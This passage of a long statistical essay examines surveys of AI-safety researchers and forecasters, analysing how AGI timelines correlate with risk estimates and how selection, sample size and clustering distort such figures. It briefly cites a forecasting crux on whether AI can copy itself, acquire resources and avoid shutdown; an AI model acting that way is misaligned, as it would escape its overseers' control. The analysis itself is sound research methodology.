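Timelines were more clearly linked to priorities. Attendees rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average for AI systems seizing power against human wishes was −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. This doesn't directly show that the second group saw less danger, since someone can think a problem is very dangerous but already well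 funded. One reader also suspected that some attendees had imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one.

### Who wasn't there

The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety, and several readers objected. One thought the invitations had favoured people with views common around effective altruism and at two of its office hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. This reader guessed that such people do about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted the description as fair for an event focused on existential risk.

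A second reader thought this reply missed the point, because other groups also care about existential risk. The reader listed five:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and people who share its views
- Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI
- academic machine learning researchers
- people around the AI company Anthropic
- people who see safety as a social and political problem involving many agents

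An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The second reader proposed a stricter test, whether each group's biggest critics of the consensus had been invited, and guessed that the Summit would get a medium score. The reader also doubted that an average over so many attendees could describe "leaders", since only a few people in each group shape its thinking.

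titotal pointed out that the Summit selects for early timelines as well as for concern, though to a lesser extent. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI and don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

The organiser replied that the results roughly matched what attendees had written in their memos, and that the main lesson was how widely their views ranged. The risk estimates did range widely, but half of the AGI dates fell within five years of each other.

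Most of this argument was about averages. The ethicists may matter most for the correlation, because they would give late dates and probably low estimates of risk, which would raise r. Adding more people from MIRI would raise the average risk estimate, but the effect on r would depend on the dates they gave.

An earlier edition of the meeting, held in 2023 with about 160 people, gives some idea of how such a group is chosen. A committee of eight chose some of the guests, and about 25 others recommended people from their own networks (Labenz and Thomson, 2023, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*). The organisers wanted them to recommend people who were less well known elsewhere in the community. This should have widened the range of views somewhat, though everyone still had to be known to someone in the network.

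### A 2021 survey without dates

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran an earlier survey of the community in May 2021 and published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it within OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy. It reached roughly 117 people, and 44 (about 38%) replied.

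For both questions, respondents estimated the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first question gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

Bensinger didn't ask about timelines, so the survey can't show how timing and risk vary together. But it shows that the community is less uniform than its members may think. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% for a question close to the survey's first. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did safety or strategy research, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%.

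The results also depended heavily on who replied. The five people who named MIRI as their employer gave an average of 80% on the second question, while those who named another organisation gave 28%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations at around the same time and got a mean of 23%, compared with Bensinger's 40%. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation in their survey was from MIRI. If MIRI's share of Bensinger's affiliated respondents had been that small, the average for that group would have dropped from about 37% to 29%, a drop equal to roughly half the gap between the surveys. The questions were also worded differently, and Carlier and colleagues' list of possible answers had many more options below 10% than above 90%.

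Some people may also be reluctant to give their real probabilities. One reader discussing Bensinger's results recalled feeling "a little uneasy" about doing so in a different survey of similar people in August 2020. They had put 65% on things they expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They still answered truthfully, but had noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities of powerful AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off.

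If some people tone down both their timelines and their risks while others tone down neither, the shared error adds to r.

### Correcting for a narrow range of dates

*Range restriction* is the change in a correlation when a sample covers only part of the population's range of views. Nobody at the Summit gave a 50% date after 2045, although many AI researchers do. With so little variation in dates, other influences on people's risk estimates can obscure the effect of timing.

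Psychologists know the problem from hiring and university admissions, where they can compare test scores with later performance only for the people who were hired or admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students who passed. An exam could screen out weak candidates very well and still correlate only weakly with later grades among the students who passed.

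The standard correction is

R = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation in the sample, R is the correlation in the population, and u is the population's standard deviation on the selected variable divided by the sample's.

The formula assumes that only people's timelines affected whether they entered the sample. In that case, selection removes people with late dates, but it doesn't change how risk estimates depend on dates or how much they scatter around that trend. If we measure both answers in the Summit's standard deviations, a date one unit earlier goes with a risk estimate 0.25 units higher. Timing accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625 of the variance in risk estimates, and the remaining 0.9375 is scatter.

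Now suppose the population's timelines are twice as spread out. The same trend accounts for 0.25² × 2² = 0.25, the scatter is still 0.9375, and the total is 1.1875. The correlation is the square root of the share that timing accounts for:

R = √(0.25 / 1.1875) = 0.46

If timelines are three times as spread out, R is 0.61.

*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains that every version of the correction needs the ratio u, but nobody knows its value here. On a logarithmic scale, the HLMI dates from ESPAI are a little under twice as spread out as the Summit's AGI dates. Measured in years, the gap is much bigger. One reader of the Summit results noted that the middle half of ESPAI's dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, a span of at least 75 years, compared with five years for the Summit. Using that ratio of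 15 in the formula gives an R of 0.97.

The near-perfect correlation between timing and risk is not credible. The formula assumes that the trend continues in a straight line, which is impossible here. In the Summit data, risk estimates fall by about 1.6 percentage points for each later year, so the line reaches zero in around 2055, and anyone with a later date would need a negative probability of catastrophe. The formula also assumes that risk estimates vary equally widely at every date, which can't be true if the estimates for late dates cluster just above zero. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of how test makers use such corrections, argues that researchers rarely test these assumptions and that the results are untrustworthy until they do.

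The ratio may also reflect more than selection. Another reader thought the Summit's dates were closer together partly because the organisers asked about 90% of jobs instead of all of them. The first reader thought the difference in who answered mattered more. That reader had earlier argued that the survey understated the variation in timelines, citing the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence were 168 years apart. A third reader replied that this range is one person's uncertainty, while the survey shows how much 50% dates vary between people. The formula uses only the variation between people.

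It isn't clear which population the correction should describe. For a job test, the obvious choice is everyone who applied, but *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* identifies this as the main difficulty, because people choose whether to apply. For the Summit, the population could be everyone who works on AI safety, all AI researchers or all adults, and each would need a different u.

A rough calculation suggests that shorter timelines were not the only way the Summit's respondents were selected. The typical HLMI date in ESPAI was 20 years away, while the Summit's median AGI date was seven years away. Suppose the correlation among AI researchers were 0.46, ESPAI's risk estimates followed a bell curve on a log scale, and the Summit had selected people only for their earlier dates. Its median risk estimate would then be about 11%, compared with 5% in ESPAI, but it was 25%. Some of the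 difference may arise because the Summit's figure includes causes other than AI, but people probably also joined the field because they were worried.

### When people join because of both beliefs

*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes *indirect* restriction, in which selection depends on a third variable related to the two being correlated. In surveys of the AI safety community, the third variable is whether someone works on AI safety, which depends on both beliefs. This selection can weaken the correlation between the beliefs or even reverse it.

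*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people who are good at academic work, sport or both. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, they will be negatively correlated among students, because a student who is bad at sport must have got in for academic ability. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. In the AI safety community, someone with a late timeline may have joined because they consider AI extremely dangerous, while someone who sees only a modest risk may have joined because they expect AI very soon. Later timelines would then go with higher risk estimates within the community, even if the two were unrelated in the wider population.

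To see how large the effect can be, let x be how early a person's timeline is and y how high their risk estimate is, both in standard deviations from the population average. Suppose that the population correlation is 0.5. The sum x + y measures how strongly the two beliefs together push someone towards the field, and the difference x − y measures which belief is stronger. Their variances are

Var(x + y) = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3

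Var(x − y) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

When beliefs move together, they spread out the sum, and when they move in opposite directions, they spread out the difference. If x and y have equal variances, we can therefore recover the correlation from these two numbers:

r = (Var(x + y) − Var(x − y)) / (Var(x + y) + Var(x − y)) = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5

Now suppose that only people with an above-average sum join. If both beliefs follow bell curves, the difference is independent of the sum, so its variance is still 1. But the upper half of a bell curve has only 36% of the variance of the whole curve, which reduces the variance of the sum from 3 to 1.09. The correlation among members is

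r = (1.09 − 1) / (1.09 + 1) = 0.04

If only the top tenth join, 17% of the variance remains, and the correlation becomes negative.

| Who joins | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | r among members | r after the range-restriction correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The more concerned half | 1.09 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The most concerned tenth | 0.51 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.49 |

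The correction fails because it assumes the trend among members is the same as in the population. The error doesn't come from a bad guess about u, because the last column uses the true spread of timelines in the population. For the most concerned tenth, the correction moves the estimate further from the truth.

Researchers have seen the same pattern in data on depression. A person's depression score is the sum of their symptoms, so studying only people with high scores means selecting on the sum. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* reports that the share of non-depressed people strongly affects the results, and gives collider bias as the likely explanation. Adding people without depression makes the sample more like the whole population, and the correlations between symptoms become more positive.

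Better corrections exist for selection on several variables. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses one for medical students admitted on both school grades and test scores. This correction requires the variances and correlations of those variables among all applicants, which universities have. To apply it to the AI safety community, a researcher would need the correlation between timelines and risk in the wider population, which is the number the correction is supposed to estimate.

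Real selection is much less strict than in the table, since people also join the field because of their friends, their skills or a job offer. Suppose these other factors contribute as much as the two beliefs together to the variance of the score that decides who joins, and that the tenth with the highest scores join, rather than the most concerned tenth. If the population correlation is 0.5, r among those who join is then 0.27. The Summit's 0.25 would be unsurprising in that case, though other combinations of selection and population correlation would fit it just as well.

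Selection on the sum can't explain why the Summit's correlation is positive. A very strong belief on one question can make up for a weak one on the other, so if the beliefs were unrelated in the population, r would be −0.47 among the more concerned half. Selection can create a positive correlation if people who hold *both* beliefs are especially likely to join but some others join too, as in the earlier example of researchers who were three times as likely to answer a survey if they considered AI both close and dangerous. Both kinds of selection plausibly affect who joins the AI safety community, so we can't tell even the direction of the bias without knowing more about why people joined.

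### Adding outsiders

Widening a narrow sample by adding people from outside the community can cause the opposite error. Suppose a survey includes equal numbers of safety researchers and outsiders. Within each group, timelines and risk estimates are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The safety researchers average two standard deviations higher than the outsiders on both measures.

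In the combined sample, each group's average is one unit from the overall average on both questions. This adds 1² = 1 to each variance, making it 2, and it adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the top of the formula for r, which was zero within the groups. The result is

r = 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

Knowing someone's timeline would then help us guess their risk estimate only by revealing which group they probably belong to.

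The correlation also depends on each group's share of the sample. With the same gap between the groups, r is 0.26 if safety researchers make up 10% of the sample and 0.04 if they make up 1%.

Combining ESPAI with the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* would produce a correlation between timelines and risk estimates even if neither sample had one. The AI Digest recruited the latter survey's 421 forecasters mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In ESPAI, 38% put at least 10% on such an outcome. On a log scale, the two samples differ by about one and a half standard deviations in their timelines and one in their risk estimates. With no correlation in either sample, combining equal numbers from each would give an r of about 0.27,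 slightly more than the Summit's. Using everyone who answered would give about 0.15, because ESPAI is so much larger.

Adding other outsiders would instead lower the correlation between timelines and risk. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, almost the same as at the Summit. But only 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. The other 60% gave a lower risk than anyone at the Summit, although the Summit question also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI. If two equally sized groups have the same timelines but their average risk estimates differ by two within-group standard deviations, a correlation of 0.25 within each group falls to 0.18 when they are combined.

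Outsiders are sometimes more worried than the professionals. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median risk estimate of 70% after the event, compared with a median of 25% at the Summit.

A correlation that appears only after combining groups isn't necessarily an artefact, though. If we split the population with a correlation of 0.5 into its more and less concerned halves, the correlation within each half is 0.04. The halves differ by 1.9 standard deviations on both beliefs, measured by the spread within each half, and recombining them restores the correlation of 0.5. These numbers are almost identical to those for the two imaginary groups of researchers, but here the groups come from a single population whose members have sorted themselves by what they believe.

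The averages and correlations are not enough to distinguish these cases. In the second case, the combined correlation is the right one for the whole population, and the near-zero correlations result from splitting that population. It is a separate question whether the groups are distinct types of people, as Field argued about AI experts.

### Which people each figure describes

The Summit's correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates (r = 0.25) describes the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers. Selection isn't a problem if we only want to know how well AGI dates predict risk estimates among these 59 people. Their dates account for about 6% of the variance in their risk estimates.

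Applying the figure to everyone who works on AI safety requires an assumption about the groups that were mostly absent. That assumption could matter a lot, since five people from one institute noticeably shifted the average in Bensinger's results. His survey describes risk estimates among staff at a few organisations in 2021, before ChatGPT, and shouldn't be taken to represent the community today.

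The corrected values of 0.46 and 0.61 describe hypothetical populations in which timelines are more spread out but risk estimates depend on them the same way as at the Summit. Nobody has surveyed such a population, and AI researchers in general are unlikely to be one. The correlation in a combined sample depends on how the analyst mixed the groups, so it applies to AI researchers as a whole only if safety researchers make up the same share of the sample as of the field. For studying AI researchers in general, ESPAI's individual answers are a better starting point than any correction to the Summit's, because ESPAI invited people based on their publications, not their concern about AI.

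## How much can small forecaster panels show?

Participants in forecasting panels spend hours or even weeks on their answers, while ESPAI respondents spend a few minutes. But the panels are small, and careful answers can't make up for that when the aim is to estimate a correlation.

### Sampling error in a correlation

Suppose earlier timelines go with higher risk estimates in a large population, with a correlation (r) of 0.25, and we pick 22 people at random. We might pick several who combine early dates with low risks, which would make r in our sample too low. Another 22 people might give an r that is too high. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from each sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of such samples.

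Because r can't go above 1 or below −1, its errors are lopsided near those limits. If the true correlation is 0.9, a sample can be far too low but at most 0.1 too high. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a formula that stretches the scale near its ends, so that the errors roughly follow a bell curve of the same width whatever the true correlation is. For an r of 0.25 among 22 people, the steps are:

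1. Transform r: z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)) = 0.255
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of people: 1 / √(22 − 3) = 0.229
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction: 0.255 ± 0.450, or −0.194 to 0.705
4. Reverse the transformation, r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1), to get −0.19 to 0.61

With 22 people, an observed correlation of 0.25 is therefore compatible with a weak negative link and with a strong positive one.

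The same formula gives a study's *power*, its chance of finding a statistically significant result if the link is real. For 80% power, the transformed correlation must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Detecting a correlation of 0.25, which transforms to 0.255, requires about (2.80 / 0.255)² + 3, or roughly 123 people.

| People | 95% interval around an r of 0.25 | Power if the true r is 0.25 |
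|---|---|---|
| 11 (one side of the 2023 collaboration) | −0.41 to 0.74 | 11% |
| 22 (both sides) | −0.19 to 0.61 | 20% |
| 59 (the Summit survey) | −0.01 to 0.48 | 48% |
| 123 | 0.08 to 0.41 | 80% |
| 264 (LEAP panelists who answered the same question twice) | 0.13 to 0.36 | 98% |

Small studies that find a link tend to exaggerate it. With 22 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.42 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.25, every significant positive result will be at least two-thirds too high.

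Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At What Sample Size Do Correlations Stabilize?*, simulated adding participants to a study one at a time and found that, in typical cases, r stays close to its true value once the sample reaches about 250 people. By that standard, LEAP is just large enough and the other panels are too small.

All of this assumes a random sample and answers that follow a bell curve. Risk estimates don't follow a bell curve, and in a small panel one person's answer can matter a lot. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration entered 0.0000001% by mistake and later changed it to 0.0001%. The correction makes no visible difference to a correlation calculated in percentage points, but on a log scale it moves that person's answer by three powers of ten.

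### The persuasion tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and began with 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI and other threats. A public call directed applicants to a form that asked about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, so many of the experts had probably heard the same arguments before the tournament started.

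Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, with a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The AI experts' median was 3%, with an interval of 0.49% to 10%. These intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each median, not how much individuals disagreed. They overlap slightly, but the gap between the medians is about 2.2 times its standard error on a log scale, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

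A correlation between timing and risk would be much less certain, because few participants answered some of the timing questions. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Depending on the date in the question, 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered it, and only five of the experts specialised in AI. Even with 47 people, the 95% confidence interval around an r of 0.25 would run from −0.04 to 0.50. Part of any correlation would also come from differences between the two groups, because experts gave both higher risks and a higher median chance that Bostrom would affirm this by 2050 (45.5%, compared with 20.5% among superforecasters).

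*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. This shows they thought timing mattered, but like LEAP's conditional forecasts, it isn't a correlation between timelines and risk estimates across people.

The institute found that estimates of different risks were highly correlated. People who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons too. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how much they trust regulators. Combining experts and superforecasters would also produce some correlation by itself, because experts gave higher estimates for every extinction risk. People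 may differ, too, in how they express "very unlikely" as a number, whatever the subject. If so, an AI risk estimate partly measures that habit, and a timeline question that asks for probabilities might as well.

When a tournament has many questions, some strong correlations will appear by chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament had 172 questions, which make 14,706 possible pairs. If none of the answers were related, about 735 pairs would still pass the usual 5% significance test. A researcher should therefore choose which timing and risk questions to compare before looking at the data.

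About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts also dropped out early, which left about 111 people and reduced the experts' share of the panel from 47% to 35%. One reader of the institute's announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments that AI could cause extinction. As with non-response, that could raise the experts' average without affecting the correlation. But researchers can compare the early forecasts of people who left with those of people who stayed, which they can't do for ESPAI's non-respondents.

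### Why a team of twelve isn't twelve separate people

The formula for the standard error assumes that each person's answer is independent. If twelve teammates have read the same persuasive comment and shifted their answers towards it, those answers partly repeat one another, and the panel is less informative than its size suggests.

Let n be the number of people, m the size of each team, and s the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between teams. For estimating an average, the panel is worth

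n / (1 + (m − 1) × s)

independent people. For a correlation, the loss is smaller, because two teammates repeat each other only if the team has influenced *both* of their answers. If s is the same for both questions and the team's influence on one is unrelated to its influence on the other, we replace s with s².

One participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. For 111 people in teams of twelve, the effective sample sizes would be:

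| Share of the variance that comes from teams | For an average | For a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111 | 111 |
| 10% | 53 | 100 |
| 30% | 26 | 56 |
| 50% | 17 | 30 |

The XPT probably belongs near the top of this table, since the institute reports that few people changed their minds. Participants' accounts suggest why. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details of the question. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

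The participant with a dozen teammates would have preferred three to five people per team. Smaller teams would also make correlations more precise. If 30% of the variation in answers lay between teams, a panel split into teams of four would estimate a correlation as precisely as 87 independent forecasters, instead of 56.

Discussion can also create a correlation. If a persuasive teammate argues that AI is both close and deadly, the whole team may give earlier dates and higher risks. Suppose 30% of the variance in each answer comes from teams, and the teams that move towards early dates move equally far towards high risk. Then r will be 0.30 even if the two beliefs were unrelated before the discussion, and this result will depend on only about nine teams. Researchers can avoid this by using the forecasts people made alone, although people had thought least about these.

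### Twenty-two people from two camps

The 2023 collaboration was small because taking part required so much work. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters. For the concerned group, they looked for people they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

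Eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments. The journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), includes "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

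Participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. This can serve as a rough timeline estimate, since growth that fast would probably require very capable AI. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The lowest concerned forecast (15%) was above the highest sceptical one (11.2%). Across all 22 people, these forecasts correlated at 0.72 with the risk estimates.

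These participants were not a random sample. If they had been, the interval around 0.72 would be 0.43 to 0.88, which is clearly above zero. But most of the correlation probably comes from how the researchers selected them. If we code each concerned participant as 1 and each sceptic as 0, the correlation between that label and the initial risk estimates is 0.73, so someone's camp predicts their risk estimate about as well as their growth forecast does.

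We can estimate how much is left within the camps. The averages and ranges of the growth forecasts suggest that their correlation with the camp label is about 0.82. If growth and risk were unrelated within each camp, the overall correlation would then be

0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60

An overall r of 0.72 requires a correlation of only about 0.3 within the camps, with an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.65. Anyone can improve on this rough estimate using the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, which contains each person's camp, risk estimates and forecasts.

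The participants' reasoning is another reason not to read too much into the 0.72. Ten thought such rapid growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. One concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with rapid growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Another put it at 1% with rapid growth and 20% without, because the question counted only growth from AI under human control. This person reasoned that if humans could control AI that powerful, they had probably solved much of the problem.

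So the people who expected rapid growth were mostly the worried ones, but about half of the worried ones would have found it reassuring.

### What happens when researchers sample the extremes

Selecting people from opposite ends of a range of opinion increases r even if every answer is accurate. Suppose the population correlation is 0.25 and a study includes only people whose risk estimates are in the highest or lowest 10%. If the estimates follow a bell curve, leaving out the middle 80% makes their variance in the sample 3.25 times the population's.

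The range-restriction formula also works in this direction. The sample's standard deviation is √3.25 = 1.80 times the population's, so

r = 0.25 × 1.80 / √(1 − 0.25² + 0.25² × 3.25) = 0.42

| Who takes part | Variance of risk estimates, compared with the population | r |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.25 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Top and bottom tenths | 3.25 | 0.42 |
| Top and bottom hundredths | 7.20 | 0.57 |

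If risk estimates and another belief are uncorrelated in the population, selecting people by their risk estimates alone won't create a correlation. But the collaboration also looked for concerned participants who could present their side's views clearly, and someone who argues well that AI is dangerous this century probably also expects powerful AI fairly soon. When researchers choose people for a whole set of views, the sample can show a correlation that doesn't exist in the population.

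Sampling the extremes is a sensible way to test *whether* a link exists when the second measurement is expensive. It raises r from 0.25 to 0.42, so a study needs about 42 people for 80% power, compared with 123 in a random sample. But to find 42 people in the top and bottom tenths, researchers would first have to ask about 210 people for their risk estimates. That could make sense before an eight-week study, but it would waste effort in a two-question survey, where they could ask everyone both questions. Researchers can also estimate the population correlation afterwards if they know how widely risk estimates vary in the population and selected people only on those estimates.

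Rosenberg and colleagues wanted instead to find out why people disagree, so it made sense to bring together people who disagree strongly. They searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The best crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. This result is useful for understanding the debate even if the 22 participants don't represent anyone else.

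Adversarial collaborations often clarify a dispute without settling it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### LEAP

LEAP is much better suited to estimating a correlation. When it reported its first results, its panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute sought out experts, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies, for their standing in their fields rather than for opposing views on risk. Panelists answer a monthly survey instead of debating in teams. Despite its size, the public sample is not fully typical, because it consists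 largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. Weighting makes it match the US population on measured characteristics, but not necessarily on interest in forecasting.

If all 339 experts answered a timing question and a risk question, the 95% confidence interval around an r of 0.25 would run from 0.15 to 0.35. It would still be difficult to compare one profession's correlation with another's. If r were 0.25 among the computer scientists, r among the industry panelists would have to be above 0.52 or below −0.07 for the difference to be statistically significant.

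Combining the professions seems fairly safe, at least for forecasts of AI progress. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups across many questions, and 32 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Because the differences between groups are so small, gaps in their average timelines should explain little of any correlation in the combined data. Their average risk estimates might differ more.

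In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists forecast when AGI will arrive and, for the first time, were asked to repeat an answer to a question from the first wave. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June 2026. The median AGI dates can't show how beliefs about timing and risk vary together, but the individual answers could, because LEAP has also asked about catastrophes.

Asking the same question twice also reduces noise. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two answers has a reliability of 0.75, as long as the person's belief hasn't changed in between. Averaging two such answers to both the timing question and the risk question would make a true correlation of 0.5 appear as 0.38 instead of 0.30.

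If the dates and the risk estimates come from different monthly surveys, the first answer is less likely to influence the second. But the correlation can then include only people who answered both surveys. If 80% of the 339 experts answered each survey, and answering one was independent of answering the other, about 217 would have answered both.

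## When does a cluster of answers reflect a real group of people?

The 22 people in the 2023 collaboration formed two groups because the researchers had recruited them that way. In most surveys nobody knows beforehand whether groups exist, so researchers look for them with a clustering algorithm. Many clustering algorithms return groups even when the population has none.

### How k-means divides people

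The best-known method, *k-means*, has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k.
2. The algorithm places k centres among the answers, often at random.
3. It assigns each person to the nearest centre.
4. It moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nobody changes group.

The six imaginary respondents A to F gave dates of 2030, 2034, 2038, 2042, 2046 and 2050. If a researcher asks k-means for two groups and starts the centres at 2030 and 2050, the algorithm puts A, B and C in the early group and D, E and F in the late one. The centres then move to 2034 and 2046, nobody changes group, and the algorithm stops. The two groups account for 77% of the variance in dates, although the dates are evenly spaced. If the researcher asks for three groups instead, k-means can return three pairs, which account for 91%.

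A single bell curve gives a similar result. People in its upper half average √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and people in its lower half average the same distance below. Splitting the curve at the mean therefore "explains" 2/π ≈ 64% of the variance.

Suppose answers to several questions follow a normal distribution, with no separate groups. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, give a formula for the share of variance explained by the best cut into two groups. For two questions on the same scale with a correlation of r, the share is 64% × (1 + r)/2, or 32% if r is 0 and 48% if r is 0.5. An arbitrary cut thus looks better when the beliefs correlate more strongly. If people who give earlier dates also give higher risks, the best cut separates an "early and worried" group from a "late and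 calm" one, even if most people are in between.

The units also affect the clusters, because k-means adds up squared distances across the questions. If someone enters dates in years and risks as fractions (0.05 instead of 5%), the clusters will depend almost entirely on the dates.

K-means can also miss a real group. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows kidney cancer data with an obvious cluster of outliers, which k-means fails to separate whether it is set to find two groups or three. The algorithm minimises the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, and splitting a large group often reduces that total more than separating a small one. In a survey, k-means could miss a few extremely worried people and split everyone else into two groups.

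### Looking for a gap

A plot of the answers can show a gap between groups. But two groups of equal size, each with a bell curve of the same width, produce two humps only if their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. This is because the midpoint between the averages is a dip only if both curves bend upwards there, and a bell curve bends upwards only at points more than one standard deviation from its average.

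When two groups are exactly two standard deviations apart, their combined curve has a single flat top, yet we could guess a person's group correctly 84% of the time. So a single hump doesn't rule out two groups. Using more questions helps reveal them. If the groups are two standard deviations apart on both timelines and risk, as in the earlier example of pooling safety researchers with outsiders, they are 2.8 standard deviations apart along the diagonal, and a dip appears between them.

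The SigClust test checks whether the answers could have come from a single bell curve. The researcher divides the answers into two groups and measures the variance within them, then does the same for many data sets simulated from one bell curve with the same variances and correlations as the real answers. If the variance within the real groups is lower than in nearly all the simulated ones, the test rejects the single bell curve.

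Answers can fail a test against a bell curve without containing two groups, though. Splitting perfectly evenly spread answers in half explains 75% of their variance, compared with 64% for a bell curve, so a large enough sample of them would fail the test. Helgeson and Bair instead simulate from a distribution that follows the data closely but has only one peak, which is a better comparison for risk estimates because they rarely follow a bell curve.

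### Four classes of public concern

*Latent class analysis* has similar problems. It assumes that people belong to hidden classes and that answers to different questions are unrelated within each class. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied the method to the answers 5,255 US adults gave to nine questions about AI in August 2024.

Rafe and colleagues tried one to seven classes and compared them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, with lower scores being better. The score fell with every added class, from 114,064 for one to 97,584 for seven, so it did not identify a stopping point. They chose four because the score improved more slowly after that and because one class in the five-class solution held only 1.5% of the sample.

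Most people in the Moderate Skeptics class were "somewhat concerned" about each of six dangers, such as job loss and misuse of personal information. Concerned Pragmatists were typically "very concerned" about all six, and the Extreme Alarm class was even more worried. These three classes look like steps on a single scale. The fourth class, AI Ambivalent, was the least worried overall, but its answers varied more.

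A continuous scale would also explain why the BIC kept falling. If concern varies smoothly, answers still correlate within each class, and adding another class always removes some of that correlation. Many real classes could also produce this pattern. There is some evidence of a second dimension, since people's views on whether AI drives better than humans depended more on their trust in AI than on how concerned they were. None of the nine questions was about timing.

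### Field's two camps

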